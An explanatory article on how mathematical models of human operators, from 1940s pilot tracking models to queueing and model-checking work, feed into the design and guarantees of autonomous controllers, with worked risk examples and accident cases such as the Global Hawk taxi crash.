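# Models of human operators in the design of autonomous controllers

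## Why a controller's guarantee depends on the person operating it

An autonomous controller is the part of a machine that chooses the machine's actions without a person commanding each one. These controllers steer driverless cars, fly surveillance drones and regulate the insulin supply of people with diabetes. Most of these machines share their task with an operator, a person who supervises, directs or takes over from the machine. For example, a driver may have to retake the wheel at roadworks, or a pilot on the ground may send a drone to a new target. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) remark in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* that autonomous systems "usually do not act in isolation".

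An operator model is a mathematical description of what an operator can do and is likely to do in each situation. Engineers began writing operator models for pilots in the mid-twentieth century. Since about 2014, researchers have also used these models in software that computes a controller along with a guarantee, such as "the probability of an accident is at most one in a thousand". The guarantee covers the machine and operator together only if the calculation included a model of the operator.

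### Basic terms

A specification states precisely what the system must achieve or avoid, often with a probability bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example "The robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8" in its introduction to the mathematics.

The robot moves through a grid of six cells. In one cell, the controller can send it east or southeast. The command "east" moves it with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. This grid is a small Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of situations (states), the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The controller chooses the actions, while the probabilities represent what it cannot decide, such as a noisy sensor, a hardware fault or a person standing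 in the way.

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that picks an action in each situation. "Go east, and repeat until the robot has moved" is a strategy. The rule may depend on the whole history so far and may choose between actions at random, but for a simple aim such as reaching a target, the current state is enough. Once a strategy is fixed, chance is the only remaining uncertainty, so the probability of any outcome can be calculated. If the robot's goal were one cell to the east, the robot would reach it within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

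Synthesis means computing a controller that meets a specification within a given model. If M is the MDP, σ a strategy and φ the specification, then M under σ is a purely random process, and synthesis is the search for a σ that makes this process satisfy φ. For example, if the specification is to reach the neighbouring cell within two steps with probability at least 0.8, the strategy "go east, and repeat" satisfies it, but no strategy using only that command can reach 0.9. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the output of synthesis as either a strategy or evidence that no strategy exists. The search is practical for models far too large to inspect by hand. Feng and colleagues say that PRISM, a widely used program for such models, can handle up to ten billion states.

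Verification, the older practice, checks an existing design against the specification. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) see a clear shift from verification to synthesis in recent years, most of all in robotics.

A controller is probabilistically correct if, under the model, it meets its specification with at least the stated probability. The two-step robot is probabilistically correct for a bound of 0.8. If the real floor is slippery and "east" works only half the time, the robot arrives within two steps with probability 0.75, which is below the bound. The proof is still valid, but only for the floor described in the model.

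### From the model to the system in use

A controller's guarantee depends on assumptions about its operator, just as it depends on assumptions about the floor. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". Applying a result to a real machine therefore means claiming that the machine and its surroundings match the model in every respect the calculation relied on. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express this as an implication in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* If the guarantee holds for a model *m* and the data *x* behind it, and the assumptions hold jointly for *m*, *x*, the real system *w* and the conditions *e* it meets in use, then the guarantee holds for *w* in *e*; without the assumptions, the guarantee for the model implies nothing about *w*.

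The deployed system includes a person, whose behaviour Li and colleagues list among the conditions in *e*, along with road curvature, lighting, weather and network delay. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) classifies the people in a jointly controlled vehicle differently, as part of the environment, part of the system, or both. Either way, the calculation has to account for what the person does, because it affects the outcome.

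A design that leaves the person out still in effect assumes how the person behaves, because the probabilities that follow each action in an MDP must add up to one. If one of the controller's actions is a takeover request, the designer must specify what happens next. A designer who lets the request simply end the emergency has set the probability of a successful takeover to 1. Leaving out takeovers and operator commands altogether sets the probability of an intervention to 0, which is often wrong, since drivers do grab the wheel and drone pilots do redirect their aircraft.

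Wang and Pinto (2023) note in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that safety analysis in aviation has traditionally taken an optimistic view of operators, counting them only as a mitigation for the system's hazards. "However, humans fail too", they add. Explicit assumptions about people also seem to be scarce in the research literature. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring into 14 kinds, and human behaviour was among the nine rarest, each with less than 6% of the total. They excluded the research area devoted to human interaction with such machines, so their count describes only the mainstream of the field.

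If the assumption about the operator is false, the guarantee does not apply to the system in use. The system may still be safe, because the machine may have margin to spare or the operator may perform better than the designer assumed. But the stated probability is no longer justified, and accidents show that the error can be large. Feng and colleagues cite a Global Hawk drone that accelerated to 155 knots after a command to taxi at 6 knots.

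### A handover in numbers

Suppose an emergency arises in 2% of a vehicle's missions, and the specification allows an accident in at most one mission in a thousand, a bound of 0.001. In an emergency the controller has two options. It can hand over to the operator, who averts the accident with probability *p* and carries on with the mission. Or it can make a safe stop, which ends the mission and leaves an accident risk of 0.0008 per mission. (The stop is not perfectly safe: 0.0008 is 4% of 0.02, so one stop in twenty-five goes wrong.)

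Under handover, the accident risk is the chance of an emergency times the chance that the operator fails to avert the accident, or 0.02(1 − *p*). The specification limits this risk to 0.001, so handover meets it only if *p* is at least 0.95.

A designer who assumes *p* = 0.99 computes a risk of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, a fifth of what the specification allows. Because handover also saves the mission, synthesis will select it. The designer's arithmetic is correct, but if an operator with *p* = 0.90 uses the same software, the risk is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, twice the specified limit and ten times the designer's figure.

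| Operator's chance of averting the accident | Risk with handover | Risk with safe stop | Suitable controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | Hand over |
| 0.95 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | Hand over, with no margin |
| 0.90 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | Safe stop |

The right controller therefore differs between operators. For the first person in the table, a safe stop would abandon missions without improving safety. For the last, the safe stop is the only one of the two options that meets the bound.

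Planning for the worst operator means setting *p* = 0. The risk of handover is then 0.02, so the controller always stops. It meets the bound no matter how badly the operator would have handled a takeover, but it gives up 2% of all missions, most of which a good operator would have saved. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) write in *Human–AI Safety* that, without good human models, the safest approach has been to make rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people, and that the resulting machines are often too cautious even in ordinary encounters. Seshia and colleagues report a similar problem in verification, where a model that allows the environment to do almost anything produces so many spurious error reports that the results become useless. Even the pessimistic controller's guarantee depends on the operator, because it assumes that nobody overrides the stop.

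A controller with a more detailed operator model can do better than either fixed rule. Suppose the 0.90 is an average: the operator is alert two thirds of the time and averts the accident with probability 0.98, and is tired one third of the time and averts it with probability 0.74. If the controller can tell which is the case, it can hand over when the operator is alert, at a risk of 0.0004, and stop when the operator is tired, at a risk of 0.0008. The average risk is then about 0.00053, which is well within the bound. This controller still hands over in two thirds of emergencies, whereas a controller following the table would never hand over to this operator.

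### What an operator model describes

The probability *p* describes a capability, that is, how fast and how accurately a person can do something. Capabilities are the best-measured part of human performance. Fitts's law, for instance, relates the time a person needs to point at a target to the logarithm of the ratio of the target's distance to its width. Capabilities also change over time. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment on vigilance, the task of watching for rare signals, in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their starting value. A drop of that size would bring a *p* of 0.99 below 0.80, although watching for signals is a different task from taking over a vehicle.

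Two operators with identical skills may make different choices. One driver takes over whenever traffic thickens, while another waits for the alarm. In the drone surveillance study by Feng and colleagues, the operator picks the road at certain checkpoints. The controller's plan depends on such choices because they determine which situations it will meet next. They are not errors, and better training will not necessarily change them. A designer can assign each choice a probability, if records of past behaviour support one, or assign no probabilities and look for a controller that works whatever the operator chooses.

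The machine can also affect how ready its operator is. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports a warning from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley that people who oversee automation become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over when needed. Wang and Pinto report that operators miss more failures of an automated system when the system is more reliable, an effect that researchers often attribute to complacency. These findings suggest that *p* can change with the machine, whereas the handover calculation treated it as a fixed property of the person. Suppose a designer measures *p* = 0.96 on a machine that hands over often, and then builds one that hands over rarely. The predicted risk is 0.0008. If the rarer handovers have lowered *p* to 0.93, the actual risk is 0.0014, which exceeds the bound.

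Only some descriptions of an operator can be used to synthesize a controller. Wang and Pinto distinguish descriptive models, which explain behaviour in ordinary language, computational models, which a designer can run to test particular scenarios, and formal models, which support proofs about every case within the model. Synthesis with a probability bound needs a formal model that includes probabilities, but Wang and Pinto found that the formal operator models they compared generally lacked support for uncertainty. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) still calls the construction of human models that support formal safety guarantees "a major challenge", because human cognition varies, depends on context and is only partly observable.

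Planning the combined system means choosing the machine's strategy, the division of tasks between machine and person, and the timing of the machine's requests in one calculation. The usual alternative is to settle the machine's behaviour first and give the operator whatever work is left. A research project described on Grantome, a database of research grants, aims to design controllers and interfaces jointly and to work out what "provably correct" should mean for a system with a person in it. In the handover example, the joint calculation could include the timing of the request. If a warning a few seconds earlier raised the weaker operator's *p* from 0.90 to 0.96, the risk of handover would fall from 0.002 to 0.0008, the same as for a safe stop, and most of the missions would continue.

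## Early mathematical models of operators: tracking and supervision, 1940s to 2012

The first operator models described people who steered a machine continuously. Aircraft designers wanted such a model early on, but many doubted that anyone could write one. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes two early researchers, Crowley and Skan, who considered a mathematical study of piloted flight almost impossible because a pilot changes his methods to suit each machine.

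By the 1940s, engineers had a mature theory of feedback control, which deals with systems that measure and correct their own error, and the war had produced weapons that worked only with a person in the control loop. In England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin studied how gunners moved a power-driven gun in response to aiming errors. He split each gunner's response into a part that a linear equation could predict from the error and an irregular remainder, which he called the remnant. Later pilot models kept this split.

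### The crossover model

The standard experiment is a tracking task. A screen shows only the error, the difference between where the system should be and where it is. A random-looking signal keeps moving the target, and the operator uses a small stick to hold the error near zero. McRuer and Krendel describe trials in which a professional instructor pilot performed this task while the experimenters changed what the stick controlled.

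| What the stick sets | What the operator responds to | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The error accumulated over time | 0.18 s |
| Velocity | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | The rate at which the error changes | 0.43 s |

(The position figure comes from a different person, a relatively untrained non-pilot.)

The operator behaves differently in each row, but the result is the same. In every case, operator and machine together move the output at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier:

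dm/dt = ω_c · e(t − τ)

Here *m* is the output, *e* the error, τ the delay and ω_c a constant called the crossover frequency. Control engineers call this relationship the crossover model and write it as Y_p·Y_c = ω_c e^(−τs)/s, where Y_p stands for the pilot, Y_c for the aircraft, 1/s for accumulation over time and e^(−τs) for the delay. The system closely follows movements much slower than ω_c and responds little to much faster ones.

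As Crowley and Skan said, pilots change their methods. The changes compensate for differences between aircraft, so a designer who knows the aircraft can still predict roughly what the pilot will do.

The main design use is to check stability. A late correction can push the error the wrong way. In a feedback loop, an oscillation at the crossover frequency sustains itself if the correction lags by 180 degrees. Accumulation over time accounts for 90 degrees of this lag, and the delay adds ω_cτ radians, or 57.3·ω_cτ degrees. Whatever is left is the phase margin:

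phase margin = 90° − 57.3° · ω_cτ

Before building a new display, an engineer can calculate how its delay will affect stability and tracking. At ω_c = 4 rad/s, a delay of 0.2 s leaves a phase margin of about 44 degrees. If the display adds 0.1 s, the margin falls to about 21 degrees. The loop is still stable but oscillates noticeably after a disturbance, and it becomes unstable when the total delay reaches 0.39 s, where ω_cτ = π/2. The pilot can restore the 44 degrees by responding more gently, at about 2.7 rad/s, but then follows fast movements less well.

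The same calculation shows why acceleration controls are hard to use. With the instructor pilot's delay of 0.43 s, the control loop would be unstable at a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s, and a phase margin of 44 degrees would require lowering the frequency to about 1.9 rad/s. This is a reason to use electronics that make the stick command velocity instead. McRuer and Krendel list spacecraft attitude control as an example of acceleration control when the damper is off and of velocity control when it is on.

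The delays in the table are rough because the experimenters found them by sliding one recorded trace over another until the two matched. The crossover model itself has much broader support. McRuer and Krendel mention an enormous number of measurements since 1957 and judge that researchers already knew more about some tasks with one input and one output than remained to be learned. The measurements come from well-practised people who gave one control their full attention. MathWorks still supplies the model as a block in its engineering software, but warns that it is valid only around the crossover frequency and not for sudden inputs such as a step.

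According to McRuer and Krendel, adaptation also causes the pilot stress, demands concentration and reduces the ability to cope with the unexpected. Two aircraft with the same phase margin can therefore leave their pilots with very different amounts of spare capacity.

### The optimal control model

The crossover model describes how the pilot behaves. In 1970 Kleinman, Baron and Levison proposed a way to compute this behaviour from the pilot's aim and limitations. Their optimal control model assumes that a trained operator performs as well as possible given human delay and imprecision. Bacon and Schmidt (1984) present the model as a standard problem in control theory, the optimal control of a linear system with a time delay and measurement noise.

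Johannsen and Rouse, in *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems Tasks*, outline its parts. The operator sees the displays late and with some random error. A Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, combines what the operator sees with what the operator expects the aircraft to do. A predictor then makes up for the delay. For example, if the nose was 3 degrees too high 0.2 s ago and was falling at 5 degrees per second, the best guess is that it is now 2 degrees too high. Finally, the operator chooses the stick movement that minimises a weighted cost, in its simplest form

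J = E[q·x² + r·u²]

where *x* is the error, *u* the stick movement, E the average, and *q* and *r* say how much the operator cares about accuracy and about effort. A muscle lag and a second source of noise affect the movement itself. Raising *r* relative to *q* produces a gentler operator with a lower crossover frequency.

The model represents the operator as a strategy found by optimisation, much as a designer would synthesise a controller. This makes it easier to apply to an aircraft with several displays and controls, because the designer can enter the new equations and compute the pilot's response. Early tests compared its predictions with the average measured responses of three people using position and velocity controls. Agreement in these tests is encouraging but limited evidence, weaker than a correct prediction for a new task would be, because the modeller also chooses the weights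 and noise levels.

### From steering to monitoring

In the late 1970s, Johannsen and Rouse asked how much of an ordinary task tracking models cover. Each wrote down in detail what he would do on a drive between their houses. The combined record included steering and braking, but also looking around, estimating distances, planning and daydreaming. They concluded that tracking models capture only a small part of driving, mostly the innermost control loops, and that even aircraft designers did not use them as everyday tools.

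Work that is mostly monitoring is even less like the tracking task. The supervisor of an autopilot may not touch the controls for an hour, which leaves no control movement for the crossover model to describe. The important questions are whether the supervisor notices a problem, how long they take to understand it and what they then decide to do. Steering models can help predict whether a person who has already taken the stick and settled into the task can keep the machine stable, but this is only one part of estimating the probability *p* that an operator averts an accident after a handover.

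In the tracking task the operator tries to remove every error, whereas Johannsen and Rouse point out that a driver is content to be anywhere within the lane. They suggest modelling the driver with a "target tube", a region inside which no correction is necessary. Some parts of the optimal control model proved useful beyond steering, and they report applications of its key elements to monitoring and decision tasks. But predicting a supervisor's next action also requires knowing the supervisor's plan, and they saw no general mathematical theory of planning.

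### Driving automation designed around the driver's skills

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, used a model of the driver to decide which parts of driving to automate. Their example was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and a set distance behind another car. They describe a driver as having three skills for managing speed: holding a speed, following a car, and braking to avoid a collision. The driver uses one skill at a time and switches when it no longer suits the situation.

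In Goodrich and Boer's model, the switch to braking depends on two quantities that a driver can perceive. Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, has a headway of 1.5 s and a time to collision of 6 s. The model assumes that drivers keep using a skill as long as its benefits outweigh its risks, a rule known as satisficing, rather than looking for the best possible action. Goodrich and Boer estimated the benefits from how fast the gap was closing when drivers did not brake, and the risks from the headways at which drivers began to brake.

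In the main experiment, people drove a simulator with ordinary cruise control set to 20 m/s while other vehicles cut in front of them. The fitted boundary correctly classified more than 85% of cases as braking or not braking. In a second experiment, professional drivers drove real cars on a test track, and the boundary produced one false alarm and no misses. In both experiments, though, Goodrich and Boer chose the boundary that best separated the cases they had collected. The results are therefore good evidence that drivers switch at a fairly sharp boundary, but weaker evidence that the boundary would predict when a new driver brakes.

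They conclude from this that cruise control should reach its limits where the driver would start to brake anyway. Drivers then know from experience when to take over. If the cruise control also brakes moderately hard, the limit moves to a point that drivers have never had to recognise, and they would have to learn it or rely on a warning.

An earlier simulator study by Nilsson, which Goodrich and Boer cite, provides some support. It tested a cruise control with limited active braking. Drivers expected too much of the system, and most waited for a warning before they intervened. Reduced alertness did not explain the collisions. Goodrich and Boer interpret the drivers' behavior as a "wait and see" attitude caused by the misplaced limit. This seems plausible, but they report no experiment comparing two cruise controls that differ only in where their limits lie.

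They also expected drivers to prefer automation that brakes as people do. To test this, they installed two simple distance controllers in instrumented cars and compared them with professional drivers. The professionals first matched the speed of the car ahead and then adjusted the gap smoothly. Test drivers rejected automatic control that braked hard when the two cars had nearly the same speed, or that braked, coasted and braked again in a surging pattern. Two of the professional drivers each kept a consistent following distance, but the distances clearly differed, so one setting would not have suited both.

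The design rule depends on the driver paying attention. Goodrich and Boer suggest that steering, which remained the driver's job, helps keep attention on the road. Their model does not include learning, so it cannot predict how a driver's boundary might move after months of using the system.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who supervises several machines may handle each one well and still have too little time for all of them. Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles and reviewers of software agents have this kind of job today.

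Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define two times that matter here. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. The largest number of vehicles that one operator can handle is called the fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, is NT/IT + 1, where NT is the time a vehicle can run unattended and IT is the time the operator needs to serve it. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can serve NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the first vehicle. If each vehicle runs for 60 s on its own and needs 15 s of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

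This leaves out the time the operator needs to work out what a vehicle has been doing. If that takes 10 s, each visit takes 25 s and the fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can fully supervise three vehicles. With four, a complete round takes 100 s, but each vehicle needs attention again 85 s after its last visit began, so it spends 15 s of each round waiting in a degraded state. With five, the wait is 40 s.

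Fan-out is a quick way to rule out an overloaded design, but it uses averages and gives little information about how well the team will perform. Crandall and colleagues therefore replaced the averages with four probability models estimated from recorded sessions. The models describe how a vehicle's situation changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the operator is busy elsewhere, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator picks next. A simulation draws from the four models in turn to produce a complete artificial mission.

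They tested the method on 64 people, who directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The operators had eight minutes to collect objects from a building and get every vehicle out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for the work of identifying an object in camera images. One group of sixteen worked without aids. A second group had software that suggested cities and was right about 70–75% of the time. A third had vehicles that chose their own destinations if the operator left them idle for 15 s, and a fourth had both aids.

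Operators collected more objects as their teams grew to six vehicles, but eight vehicles brought no significant further gain. Losses also rose with team size.

Crandall and colleagues then built their model using data from the unaided group alone and tried to predict the other three groups' results. To represent the city suggestions, for instance, they shortened the recorded search times based on a separate trial in which the aid had saved about five seconds per search. They ran the simulation 5,000 times to estimate the unaided teams' results, and corrected later predictions for the errors in those estimates.

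For the city suggestions, every prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval of what people achieved. For the self-directing vehicles, the predicted number of objects was also within the interval, but people with two vehicles lost more vehicles than the model predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest that these operators may have trusted the automation too much, but had no direct evidence of this. With both aids, the model overestimated the number of objects and underestimated losses at every team size, although only one of these predictions fell outside its interval.

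These are better tests than a fit to existing data, because the model used no data from the aided groups. With sixteen people in each group, however, falling inside a confidence interval is not a very strict test. The predictions for the combined aids also all overestimated the system's performance. This may be because the method assumes that a new aid changes only the part of the model it directly affects and leaves the operator's other habits unchanged. Crandall and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for changes that alter workload, trust or awareness.

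### Pacing the operator's work

In both fan-out and the four-part simulation, the operator handles tasks as they arrive. Queueing theory, which Johannsen and Rouse recommended for this kind of work, treats the tasks as customers and the operator as the server. It also lets a designer control the flow by having software select which task to present next and when.

In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), Chien, Lewis and colleagues compared three ways of queuing tasks for people who supervised several robots in a search for victims. The tasks came in an open queue, a first-come-first-served queue or a queue that put the shortest job first. Shortest-job-first matched the best result on every measure except missed victims, where first-come-first-served did better. The other two queues each came last on at least one measure. Software can therefore schedule a person's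 attention usefully, although the best order depends on which errors matter most.

Savla and Frazzoli (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, considered the timing. In their model, the time an operator needs for a task depends on how busy the operator has recently been. The idea comes from psychological findings that relate performance to mental arousal. Siew, in *Task allocation policies for State Dependent queues*, describes the mechanism as arousal that rises while a person works on a task and falls otherwise. One simple way to write this is

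dx/dt = (b − x)/T

where *x* is recent utilisation between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise, and *T* sets how quickly the past fades. The time per task is then a function of *x*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator works fastest when busy about 70% of the time:

| Share of time busy | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 s | 40 |
| 70% | 30 s | 84 |
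| 100% | 50 s | 72 |

If 80 tasks arrive per hour and the software presents each one as soon as the operator is free, a temporary backlog can push the operator to 100% utilisation. The operator then completes only 72 tasks per hour, and the backlog grows by eight every hour. If the software instead holds tasks back to keep utilisation near 70%, the operator rests for about 13 s after each task, even when others are waiting, but completes 84 per hour, so the backlog shrinks.

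A threshold policy releases a task only when the operator's recent utilisation is below a set level. Savla and Frazzoli prove that, when all tasks require the same amount of work and arrive on a fixed schedule, a suitable threshold policy is "maximally stabilizing", meaning that it keeps the queue from growing without limit at every arrival rate that any policy could sustain. The maximum throughput is higher when the work per task varies randomly than when all tasks are equal.

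"Best" here refers only to the load the operator can sustain. Their earlier paper, *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), left the separate problem of minimizing the average wait for future work. The proof also concerns only how many tasks the operator finishes, correctly or not.

This work includes the operator model in the calculation, and the resulting theorem covers the operator and software together. But there is little evidence from people to support the model. The 2009 paper calls it only "loosely inspired" by human operators, and Savla and Frazzoli describe their data from people as preliminary. Whether the policy helps depends on how accurate the model is. If the operator in the table needed 40 s per task at full load instead of 50 s, working without a break would yield 90 tasks per hour, and the enforced pauses would reduce the output.

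## Automation problems found in use, and attempts to predict them, from 1983

Most early operator models described practised people doing a steady stream of work, but the operator of an automated plant gets little practice and is needed mainly when something has gone wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and cockpits to explain why this combination causes trouble.

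### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with each other, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. They usually consist of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

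Taking over control requires manual skill. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output rises or falls smoothly, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge notes that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to respond and when, which correspond to the crossover frequency and the delay in the crossover model. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore make the process swing when taking over, and may then be unable to tell whether the plant or their own control action is at fault. Takeovers also tend to happen when the process is behaving abnormally, so they require more skill than routine control.

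Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations of operators would not have. Even an expert needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden failure does not have that time.

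Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

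Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for those decisions.

These effects can cancel out an improvement in the machine. In the handover example, the operator averted the accident in 96% of emergencies, which left a risk of 0.0008 per mission. Suppose engineers halve the number of emergencies, to 1% of missions, but the operator gets less practice as a result and averts only 90% of the accidents. The risk then rises to 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010. Bainbridge gives no such figures. She argues from other people's studies and her own knowledge of the industry, and a designer cannot use her paper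 to calculate how quickly an operator's skill will decline.

Her remedies depend largely on how much time there is to respond to a failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. She says engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

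To preserve skills, she suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, training should teach general strategies. The most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because they rarely need a person to step in. She also wants automation to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control.

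### Mode confusion in a cockpit

Even pilots who fly often can misjudge what their automation is doing. A modern autopilot has many modes, and the same control can have different effects in each. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, define mode confusion as a mismatch between the automation's actual mode and the mental model that guides the pilot's actions. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, stressed that such automation also changes modes by itself, for example on reaching a certain altitude. Pilots can miss these changes.

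*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In the autopilot as Rushby describes it, the pilot chooses whether the aircraft climbs at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. The pilot can separately arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. If capture is off, the climb continues indefinitely.

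The aircraft was at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared it to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a climb at fixed airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off. The autopilot entered a special levelling-off mode, which also disarmed capture.

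A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. A few seconds earlier, this would only have made the aircraft climb faster towards 5,000 feet. Now it cancelled the levelling-off mode, and because capture was already off, nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

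His explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, but the autopilot later turned it off. The only sign of danger was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small display window.

Similar mismatches occur when one person hands a machine to another. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes an Army Hunter drone whose autopilot a maintenance worker had switched off and forgotten to switch back on. The pilot who flew the take-off by hand did not need the autopilot, so did not notice that it was off. The next pilot controlled the drone by setting its heading, speed and altitude, which works only with the autopilot on. He did not realise that the aircraft was descending, and it crashed.

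### The Global Hawk taxi accident

The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, flew and taxied automatically, following a stored mission plan. On 6 December 1999, one cut short a test mission because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay and returned to Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Innovative Development*, a RAND report on the test programme, says that air traffic congestion forced the aircraft to use a secondary contingency plan. It landed without incident, but nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan.

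According to Williams, the planning software set a speed of 155 knots, the drone's descent speed, between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a specified amount. The developers had not expected two waypoints on the ground to differ that much, but two in this plan did, so the software set a taxi speed of 155 knots without the crew's knowledge. When the crew told the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated until it could no longer make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

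Accounts differ on the speeds. Feng and colleagues report a 6-knot command and cite Williams for the accident, but Williams does not mention that command or say that the aircraft reached 155 knots. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports the Air Force's statement that the aircraft had been "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at 155 knots. The accounts agree that the planned speed was far too high for taxiing.

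Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, attributes the accident to a "software glitch". In Williams's account, the software did what its developers had specified, so the cause is harder to locate. The remaining safeguard was the people who checked the plans, and they were overloaded. *Innovative Development* says that a mission took weeks or months to plan and could have hundreds of waypoints, and that test staff were working on five or more plans at once. The Air Force squadron that helped with planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown.

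After the accident, the programme stopped flying until March 2000. It changed its procedures for validating plans, and the Air Force's flight test centre took over responsibility for testing from the manufacturer. These changes were sensible, but they came after the crash. Accident statistics have the same limitation, since they can reveal recurring problems only once enough aircraft have crashed. In an earlier review, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) sorted military drone accidents into categories such as human factors, maintenance and aircraft faults.

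### Searching for mismatches before anyone flies

Model checking is a way to look for such problems in a design. An analyst describes a system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, described the autopilot as one such system and the pilot's mental model as another. He ran the two side by side and had the program search for a sequence of events after which they disagreed.

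Rushby's description of the autopilot includes only which of four modes controls the climb and whether capture is armed. In the pilot's simpler mental model, capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot turns it off. This model omits the levelling-off mode. The omission would be harmless if the pilot could safely ignore that mode.

The two descriptions agree as long as

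B = (A or C)

where *B* means that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, *A* that capture is armed and *C* that the autopilot is in its levelling-off mode. The program, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), starts from an initial state and applies every rule that could come next: the pilot presses a button, the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude, or the aircraft reaches it. It does the same from each new state and checks the condition every time. The search ends when it finds a violation or runs out of new states. In this case it found a violation after three events:

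| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off | Aircraft will level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is essentially what happened to the captain in the simulator. The search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Four modes and two yes-or-no facts give at most 16 combinations, but Rushby notes that engineers in other fields routinely check tens of millions of states.

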